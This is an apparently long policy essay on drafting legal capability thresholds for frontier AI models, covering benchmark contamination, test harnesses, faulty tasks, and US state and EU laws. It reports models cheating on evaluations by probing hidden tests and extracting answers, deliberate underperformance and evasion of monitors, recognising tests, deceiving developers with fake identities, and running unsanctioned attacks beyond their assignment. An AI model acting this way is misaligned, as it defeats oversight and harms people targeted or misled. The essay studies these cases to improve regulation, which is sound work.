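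A published list also lets developers train for the test. With ordinary benchmarks, this raises scores, sometimes unintentionally, because old test cases end up in the training data. On one benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% when the test left out historical software flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, since the new cases may have been harder. Under a compliance requirement, a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason to lower its score instead. It could train its model to fail the 32 named steps while leaving the underlying skill mostly intact. An evaluator who repeated the public exercise would then get the same low score.

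Secret tasks make both kinds of training harder, and replacing them regularly limits the damage from leaks. But secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI found the error and disclosed it. If the clause had concerned breaking in from outside, those 23 successes would not have counted, and a developer forbidden to see the exercise would have had little way of knowing there was anything to dispute. One remedy is to let an independent reviewer inspect the test before a verdict, and to publish each set of tasks once it is no longer in use. An open set like *AgentCyberRange* can be used alongside the secret one, since outsiders can at least repeat its results.

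Rotating tasks also takes a lot of work. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. A test that takes a regulator five months to build may be out of date by the time it is first used. New tasks must also be about as hard as the old ones, or the threshold will change without anyone having decided to change it. Evaluators can check this by running the same older models on both sets enough times to compare their scores reliably.

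A requirement can reduce gaps by covering several pathways. A biological requirement, for example, could test a simple route as well as an advanced one, which would partly address Jia and colleagues' concern. But more tests also produce more false alarms. If a model counts as over the threshold whenever it fails any one of ten independent tests, and each test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, then about 40% of harmless models will be flagged at least once. The drafter can demand stronger evidence on each test, which requires more runs, or treat a single positive result as a reason to investigate further rather than as enough to decide that the model is over the threshold.

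Even secret and varied tasks can't test for a danger that nobody has thought of. To cover such dangers, a requirement needs a general clause as well as a list of tasks, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention has one as well as its schedules. The clause might allow the regulator to treat a model as over the threshold on strong evidence that it gives equivalent help by a route that no listed task covers. This brings back some of the vagueness that the tasks were meant to remove, because someone has to decide what is "equivalent". The vagueness does less harm if the listed tests settle ordinary cases and the regulator has to publish its evidence before using the clause. The regulator could also compare the new danger with a listed one, for example by asking whether the model shortens an attack by as much as a model that just passes the 32-step exercise. That is a narrower question than whether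 the model is dangerous.

A developer would fairly object if the regulator used the clause to penalize a release that had complied with every published test. The drafter could apply the clause only to what the developer does after receiving notice, and require the regulator to turn each new finding into a listed task within a fixed time. That would protect developers from being penalized under requirements added after release, but a model with a newly discovered danger would stay in use until the notice took effect. If the model's weights were already public, notice would come too late to change much.

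## How test conditions change the verdict

A requirement can state its tasks, pass mark and number of runs and still not determine the result, because someone has to choose the test conditions. The 150 km limit on Iraq's missiles had this gap until experts settled how to assess the Al Samoud 2. In 2026, evaluators published several AI model results that could fall above or below a legal threshold, depending on conditions few legislators would think to specify.

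### When a model cheats

METR (2026), a research organization that tests advanced models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks at a 50% success rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the suite as more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. But METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

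The estimate depended on how METR scored those runs. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard rule, gave 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. If a law required safeguards for models with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would need them under the second and third methods but not the first.

None of the three ways to score a run in which the model cheated is clearly right. The model might also have been able to solve the task without cheating, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not use. Leaving the run out left METR with no data on several of the informative long tasks. The 95% interval around 71 hours runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these figures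 a robust measurement.

METR's standard rule makes sense when developers want high scores, because it removes the reward for cheating. Under a compliance requirement, the rule rewards cheating, because a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved gets a shorter horizon, and its developer may escape the duties. A better clause would treat a run with cheating as no result and require the tester to repair the task and rerun it until there are enough clean runs. It should also specify the exact instructions given to the model, since METR believes their wording affects how often models cheat.

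The clause would also need to define cheating. METR's definition includes exploiting bugs in the test environment, while AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses the word for shortcuts that are out of scope or against the rules. A tester who read METR's definition literally could discard the successful attacks on Zero Energy, because they exploited the misconfigured router. AISI counted them, which seems right for a test of hacking, where finding such mistakes is part of the skill.

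Evaluators also have to detect the cheating. AISI used an automated monitor to search the records of its cyber tests and found attempts to cheat by every model it examined. It treats its counts as a lower bound. Asking the models was less reliable than searching the records, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found leaked solutions and manipulation of the scoring in its own test records. A regulator who receives a score without the records cannot tell which of METR's three methods it reflects.

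### The software around the model

Evaluators test a model through a harness, the software that gives it tasks, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can affect the result. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games.

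In September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses on the same day. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six settings that control how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
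|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra would score above a 50% pass mark at every setting under the Provider Adapter, but at only the top three of six settings under the Standard harness. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000 and the best Standard run about $26,000, so a developer could not defend the lower Standard scores as the ones that ordinary users can afford.

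ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A legal rule could call for either. To decide whether a model matches "the most advanced models", as the AI Act requires, a regulator needs to test them all on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol but much smaller than the one reported.

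If the rule concerns a dangerous ability, the higher score is the relevant one, because users can have those features too. OpenAI had itself argued for the more generous conditions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), reporting that Sol did far better when the software retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. A developer has an incentive to make that argument when a high score helps sell its product. If a high score brought legal duties, the same developer might argue for the Standard harness instead.

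A drafter could settle this by requiring both tests and using the higher score. The clause would still have to limit which harnesses count. ARC Prize also tried a harness that let Astra run its own code, and the model wrote route planners and small software libraries for individual games. One workable limit is to count only harnesses that the developer offers to users or that the regulator names before the test. The clause also needs a computing budget, because AISI reports that raising the usual caps changes both the measured ability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

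### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, which developers long used to compare models' programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop using the set. The company had audited 138 problems that one of its older models did not consistently solve. According to the blog Useful Machines, 59.4% of these had serious faults in the tests or the problem description.

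That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If correct solutions failed on all 82, a flawless programmer would score 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%. A law with a pass mark of 90% would then have covered only a model that had seen the answers during training. OpenAI's other complaint about the test was that models had seen answers in this way.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later in the year withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test is broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken. Software engineers, five to each task, put the number at 249.

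Some of these faults cause good work to fail, for example when the tests check for a detail that isn't in the instructions. Bad work can also pass because the tests check too little of what the task requires. If broken tasks had only caused failures, no model could have scored much above 70%, so the best models must have passed some of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

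Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 30 of them broken, and a pass mark of 75%. A model that solves 60 of the 70 sound tasks and gets credit for 5 broken ones scores 65% and fails. If the broken tasks are removed, it scores 86% and passes. A weaker model that solves 45 sound tasks and gets credit for all 30 broken ones scores 75% and passes, but its score drops to 64% and it fails when the broken tasks are removed.

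Benchmarks written by experts can still contain errors. Mathematicians wrote the advanced problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath, and its corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

How reviewers look for faults also affects the result. OpenAI's February audit covered only problems that a model tended to fail, so it was suited to finding tests that reject correct work but would largely miss tests that accept bad work. Correcting only tests that reject correct work raises scores. A developer that wanted to stay below a legal threshold could do the reverse and audit only the tasks its model had passed. Independent reviewers should therefore check a random sample of both passed and failed tasks before a test has legal force. The requirement should also specify the test version and who rules on disputed tasks, and provide for rescoring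 stored answers when a correction could change a verdict. The two reviews of SWE-bench Pro differed by 49 tasks, nearly 7% of the test, so the choice of reviewer can also matter.

### The model or the product

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI used a simulated security test to check whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that others use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

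AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity. AISI explains in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that this let it measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. Under a rule that allowed unauthorized attacks in at most 10% of runs, Astra would fail and Sol would pass. But OpenAI could answer that it sells no product with the classifiers switched off. The 29.2% figure doesn't measure how often an attack would get past them.

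Both sides would have a point, because the rule does not specify whether it covers the model or the deployed product. If the worry is theft, the rule should cover the model, since a thief who copies the weights does not have to copy the filters. The model also matters for use inside the company, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal evaluation before any public release. If the rule is about what members of the public can do, it should cover the product, because a test without safeguards would overstate the danger.

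Developers' own documents mix tests run with and without safeguards. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) leave out the production safeguards, while the tests for users under 18 include the protections for that group. OpenAI explains the difference each time, but a statute that required only "a refusal rate of 95%" would not specify which arrangement to use.

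A requirement can cover both the model and its safeguards with two tests. The first, with safeguards off, determines whether the model has the ability and therefore needs safeguards. The second, with safeguards on, checks whether they work. The Commission already separates these questions when it refuses to accept planned safeguards as a reason for exempting a model. The second test needs repeating more often because a developer can quickly change a filter without changing the model.

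Testing without safeguards also carries risk. In another evaluation, AISI deliberately switched off classifiers and allowed internet access. On 28 July, its monitoring detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. A clause that requires such tests should also require containment.

Two other conditions limit what can be concluded from the September result. Another AI model simulated the software projects and the people in them, so a "completed" attack might not have worked on a real target. Astra also often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Astra might have completed attacks less often if the reply had been a firm "no", although it still occasionally completed them after AISI rewrote the instructions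 to limit the scope explicitly.

### Models that recognize a test

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of the Astra result, meaning that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI had already reported in 2025 that models sometimes recognized they were being tested, and that this made them less likely to act covertly against their instructions.

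The problem persists in newer models. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that when OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. This does not show that Astra does so unprompted. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors.

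An evaluator could try to make the test look like ordinary use, but that is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent in one of its closed test environments identified AISI by name, despite countermeasures, and worked out part of AISI's recent research history.

A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and if models recognize tests, good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect it, and wrote that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less. A requirement that accepts a clean test as proof of compliance does not account for that concern.

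No clause can settle the matter the way a scoring rule settles how to treat cheating, but a drafter can require the tester to run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and publish the difference. If the difference is large enough to change the verdict, the clause could treat the result as inconclusive, so that whoever bears the burden of proof loses. A small difference would be somewhat reassuring, though it could also mean that the model recognized both versions as tests.

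### When the scale runs out

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long. The suite therefore couldn't reliably measure whether a model had crossed a legal threshold of 40 hours. If a regulator had to prove that a model was above the threshold, it could never do so, and the requirement would have no effect. If the developer had to prove that its model was below the threshold, the duties would apply to every model with a horizon above about 16 hours.

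Tests scored in percentages have the same weakness, because a model that scores 99.9% could be barely good enough for the test or far beyond it. According to Engadget, AISI regards the Zero Energy results as the minimum the models can do and suspects they can do more.

When models master a test, evaluators usually make a harder one, which creates another problem for a fixed pass mark. OpenAI's system card uses a set of difficult conversations that the company introduced after models had largely mastered the previous set. OpenAI warns readers generally not to compare the new scores with those in earlier system cards. A law requiring 95% on "OpenAI's safety benchmark" would have changed in meaning when the company replaced the conversations.

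Legislation is slow compared with these changes. New York's AI law takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it. In less than half that time, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from under a quarter to four fifths. If a drafter sets a threshold in the middle of the scale, the best scores could be near the top by the time the law applies.

Drafters could at least specify the range over which the test is valid and count any model that reaches the top of that range as above the threshold until the regulator adopts a harder test. This rule would catch some models that belong below the threshold, which is tolerable if the consequence is a report or a further evaluation, but much less so if it is a ban. It would also give developers a reason to help build the harder test.

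### How far a standard protocol would help

Many of these disputes are about choices that a written protocol could specify in advance, such as how to score cheating, which harnesses and safeguards to use, how much computing power to allow, and which version of the tasks applies. Two competent evaluators would then be much more likely to reach the same verdict, and a developer could predict it before release.

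Evaluators could also agree on the wrong answer. If everyone had used only the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, they would have reproduced Astra's 62.7% and concluded that it could not solve many of the games. A protocol for dangerous abilities should therefore set minimum conditions and let testers try harder than those conditions require. Testers should also publish the standard result for comparison. ARC Prize now does something similar by reporting results from both harnesses on its leaderboard. However, a protocol cannot reveal faults that no reviewer has found or make a model behave in a test as it would elsewhere.

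Government evaluators have started on the common parts. AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, and in October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that developers most urgently need. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government institutes, met in Seoul to continue outlining best practice, and AISI published an account of the meeting in July 2026. The account's title mentions both best practice and "open questions in AI measurement", which suggests that a text precise enough to attach to a law is still some way off. Until then, legislators could require evaluators to publish the conditions of each test with the score, as METR did for Sol.

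## What current laws require, and how they are revised

Legislators have mostly avoided disputes about test conditions because their laws for advanced AI models do not limit what a model may be able to do. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union use training compute to decide which developers have duties, and the three states also use revenue. Those developers must publish documents, assess risks, report incidents and, in Illinois, hire an auditor.

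California's law and the EU's rules already apply, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law requires developers to register and to protect whistleblowers from January 2027, and to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models across the country.

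### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The three states define "catastrophic risk" in nearly identical words. In the text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

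- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

A court can count the deaths and dollars lost after an incident, but an enforcer acting before one has only the words "foreseeable" and "material" to apply, because the definition gives no probability. The limit also applies to a "single incident". If criminals used a model in 100 unconnected thefts of $20 million each, no single theft would come near the limit, even though the total would be $2 billion.

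The definition excludes information that anyone can find in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". This gives the law a baseline, just as OpenAI's weapons threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. It also avoids the weakness in Meta's "uniquely enable" clause, because a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same help.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed this ban first among the differences from California's law. The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the ban and adopts California's definition, which has a lower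 casualty figure. The figures now affect only what a developer has to assess and report, not what it may release.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as the risk of significant effects on the European market, including foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole" that can spread at scale. This definition covers slow and scattered harms that the American one leaves out, but it gives enforcers no casualty or damage figure to check against.

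### What the documents can settle

SB 53's main duties fall on developers whose models exceed the compute threshold and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects. One subject is how the developer defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law does not set those thresholds. Developers with less revenue only have to publish a short report with each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois copied this structure.

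| Duty | What an enforcer can check from documents | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework (three states) | Whether it is online and covers the ten subjects | Whether a vague paragraph really describes the developer's approach |
| Follow the framework (three states) | Missed deadlines and skipped tests | Whether safeguards were "sufficient", if the framework uses such words |
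| Publish a report with each new model (three states) | Whether it appeared by the release date, with summaries of risk assessments | Whether a summary is misleading, and whether an update changed the model "substantially" |
| Report serious incidents (all four laws) | When the developer's staff learned of the event and when they reported it | Whether the event was serious enough to count |
| Hire an independent auditor (Illinois) | The contract, the payment terms and the published report | Whether the developer "substantially complied" |
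| Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risk (EU) | Records of tests and of changes made after them | Whether the tests reflect "the state of the art" and the remaining risk is low enough |
| Protect the model from theft (EU) | Security policies and access logs | Whether the protection is "adequate" |

The second duty makes companies' voluntary policies legally enforceable, since California can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework. The law refers to whatever version the developer currently publishes. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. For example, when Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, a sentence about better tracking the threat was probably enough to meet this requirement.

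This arrangement discourages precise promises. An attorney general could easily prove that a developer missed a deadline, as Anthropic reported doing in 2024, but would struggle to prove that a "strong argument" for safety was weak. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise the argument and leave out the deadline. An earlier version of the RAISE Act from the New York State Senate addressed this by requiring developers to state their compliance requirements "with sufficient detail and specificity". The amended act requires only that a developer describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which is still more than California and Illinois require.

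Deadlines for reporting incidents are precise. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once a developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred. All three allow 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, but stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone is injured or killed, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

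The break-in at Hugging Face might therefore not count as a reportable incident. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, a duty to report would depend on whether OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI itself. Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking exercise is such an evaluation. According to the California Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill published by Rep. Trahan's office, drops that condition for stolen weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reads it as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, though the commentator is not a lawyer.

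New York also prohibits large developers from developing or operating an advanced model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. This rule is easy to enforce because an official can check whether the statement is on file. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. The legislature adopted the rule in place of a prohibition aimed at the danger, which judges would have struggled to apply, but the filing requirement has nothing to do with danger. Illinois has the same filing rule.

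### Illinois's audits and Europe's duty to reduce risk

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a broader shift from self-reporting to verification. The California committee had earlier described a draft of SB 53 with yearly audits from 2030, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's bill also began with an audit requirement.

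The auditor determines whether the developer complied with the law's provisions on frameworks and reports, so a developer with an undemanding framework can pass by following it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should be able to define their own criteria instead of only validating a company's chosen approach, and warns that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". It also notes that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. Illinois's yearly audit is therefore better suited to matters that change slowly, such as who has authority to delay a release, than to a model's current abilities.

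The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of systemic-risk models to "assess and mitigate" the risks. A developer with weak safeguards may comply with California's law as long as it follows its published framework, but it could still breach the EU's Act. The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough, though. Developers can rely on the Code of Practice, which lets them define their own risk tiers, or show that they comply by other adequate means.

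The maximum fines also differ. Under the Act, these developers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal for a company with turnover of €500 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a $500 million turnover. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for each repeat violation. The European Commission has been able to impose fines under the Act since August 2026, and it can also demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

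### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord. A few days later, according to Gizmodo, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". NDTV Profit reported that the accord is legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

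The accord and Illinois's law both provide for an outside auditor. A developer that skips the audit in Illinois can face a penalty of up to $1 million, while a signatory that ignores the accord faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. State law might still help enforce the accord indirectly. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to have the accord's controls in place could have broken that law.

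### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, a Harvard economist and legal scholar, explained why legislators are precise about some matters and vague about others. A rule, such as a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour, settles in advance what is allowed. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed, leaves that decision to whoever judges the case afterwards. Rules take more work to write because someone has to study the problem first, while standards take more work to apply because each judge has to study it again and each driver has to guess what the judge will think.

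Frequency therefore matters. A rule is worth writing if

number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose a precise test of dangerous capability costs $2 million more to write than a requirement of "adequate safeguards", but saves $200,000 in legal and expert work each time someone applies it. The test pays for itself after 10 uses. If regulators apply it to 20 models a year and it stays useful for two years, it saves $8 million, four times its extra cost. If advances in models make it obsolete after four months, regulators will have applied it to only six or seven models, and the "adequate safeguards" requirement would have cost less overall.

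Rapid technical change thus favours standards, but a growing number of covered models favours rules. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful of models above the states' compute threshold today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A test that takes too much work to write now could be worth the effort in a few years, provided it doesn't go out of date faster than the number of models grows.

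The laws fit Kaplow's account fairly well. They use rules for matters that change slowly, such as the 72-hour deadline or the filing of a statement, and standards for the danger itself. The compute threshold is the exception, because it is a rule about something that changes fast. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) instead defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without any figure, so the boundary moves with the technology. That works for a research report, but a developer facing penalties under a law written this way would have to guess whether the law covered it.

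Standards have another drawback when the harm could be catastrophic. A judge who decides after a crash that someone drove too fast can still deter other drivers. But if the first case under a standard follows the release of a pathogen, the decision comes too late to help much. Regulators can reduce this problem by interpreting the standard before anyone breaks it, as the Commission did in its guidelines on general-purpose models. Legislators can also put the standard in the statute and let an agency write and revise the rules under it. The procedure for revision then matters as much as the original text.

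### Who can change the rule

The EU mostly uses this last approach. The Commission can change the Act's compute threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a regulation that the European Parliament and the member states have authorized it to write. It first consults experts from the member states and usually publishes a draft for four weeks. Once the Commission adopts the delegated act, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

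The Commission can use the same procedure to change the criteria for designating individual models. The current list includes a model's size, training data, benchmark results, level of autonomy and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Because the list gives no weights, designation is a standard that requires judgment, and the Commission alone applies it. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The procedure is fairly quick in principle, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a new threshold and had put off work on the criteria.

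In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to favour definitions that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. But the review covers only three definitions, which determine the models and developers subject to the law, and only the legislature can adopt the changes. SB 53 took about a year from its introduction in January 2025 to take effect. At that pace, a recommendation made in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028, by which time a given ability would need about a third as much training compute, even on the slower estimate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law because it "lacks updateability" and calls for agencies to be able to set binding standards.

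A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write regulations to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. From 2028, it will also send the legislature recommended changes each year. Illinois's emergency management agency will do the same for its own legislature from 2029.

Legislatures can move faster when the parties have already made a deal. New York's original RAISE Act became law on 19 December 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The amendment was introduced on 8 January 2026 and became law eleven weeks later, on 27 March, according to LegiPlex (2026). It removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the clause covering small models trained to imitate large ones. Both provisions had nominally been in force for about a week, because the original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90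 days after it became law.

### Adding nerve agents to a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how revision works when almost every government has a say. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in October 2018, seven months after the Novichok attack in England. Russia then made its own proposal.

The Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change, the change is approved unless a member state objects within another 90 days. The change takes effect 180 days after the OPCW's head notifies members of its approval. An uncontested change can therefore take up to 360 days.

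This change took nearly 20 months. The Council recommended the three countries' proposal in January 2019, but an objection sent it to the Conference, where all members vote. In November the Conference adopted it together with a revised version of Russia's proposal, and both took effect in June 2020. They were the first changes to the schedules since the Convention entered into force in 1997. One state can delay a change by objecting but can't veto it, because the Conference can decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails.

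| What changes | Who has to agree | How long it takes | How affected parties get notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own framework, under the state laws | The developer | As long as the developer needs | Publication within 30 days after the change |
| The EU's designation of one model | The Commission | No fixed period | A decision sent to the developer, and a public list |
| The EU's compute threshold or designation criteria | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | 3 to 6 months after adoption | Usually a published draft, then the period for objections |
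| New York's reporting requirements | The state's AI office | The length of a rulemaking | A published proposal open to comment |
| Definitions in SB 53 | California's legislature and governor | About a year, at SB 53's pace | A public bill, then usually some months before it applies |
| The chemical schedules | Every member state, or the Conference if one objects | Up to 360 days if uncontested | 180 days between approval and effect |

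The capability thresholds that matter most to safety are in the first row. Developers can revise these fastest, without anyone else's agreement, and give notice only after the change. A developer can therefore correct a bad threshold or loosen a good one within a week.

The slow revision of the schedules did little damage because the Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test already prohibited Novichok weapons. Adding the agents to the schedules mainly entitled inspectors to declarations about them. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risk could fill a similar gap while the Commission updates its numerical thresholds. The state laws have had no equivalent since New York dropped its ban.

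### Paperwork or evidence

Critics of these laws argue that a developer can fulfil every procedural duty and still release a dangerous model. For example, OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest cyber level when it released the model in September 2026, but that rating did not change what SB 53 required. OpenAI had to publish summaries of its risk assessments, which it could do in a system card, and follow its own framework, which lets its leadership decide whether safeguards are sufficient. Americans for Responsible Innovation had preferred the original RAISE Act because it gave the public some recourse if a company's protections were unreasonable.

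Industry groups criticized the same act as too burdensome. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that the AI Alliance Association considered it impossible to foresee every harm and expected the required safety protocols to add "layers of busy work". That complaint has some force against a duty to write about risks without any agreed way to measure them, but less against a duty to report an injury.

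Defenders reply that legislators can't yet write good capability limits and need evidence first. Bommasani and colleagues, whose study California's legislature cites in SB 53, recommended several kinds of "evidence-generating policy" because the science of evaluating AI is immature. SWE-bench Verified supports their view, since a legislature might have written that faulty test into law in 2025. Such evidence is also scarce elsewhere. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

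These laws produce limited evidence. Developers must publish summaries of their assessments, but the state laws do not require them to include the scoring rule, harness or computing budget behind a result. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and regulators will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The laws cover few developers and exclude most near misses, so the first totals may be close to zero even if the models are unsafe.

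A stricter alternative is the federal bill from September 2025 described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It would prohibit deployment unless the developer takes part in a government testing programme and hands over code, training data and model weights on request, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme would give officials far better evidence than a summary does, but the prohibition as described depends on whether the developer takes part, not on whether the model exceeds a capability limit.

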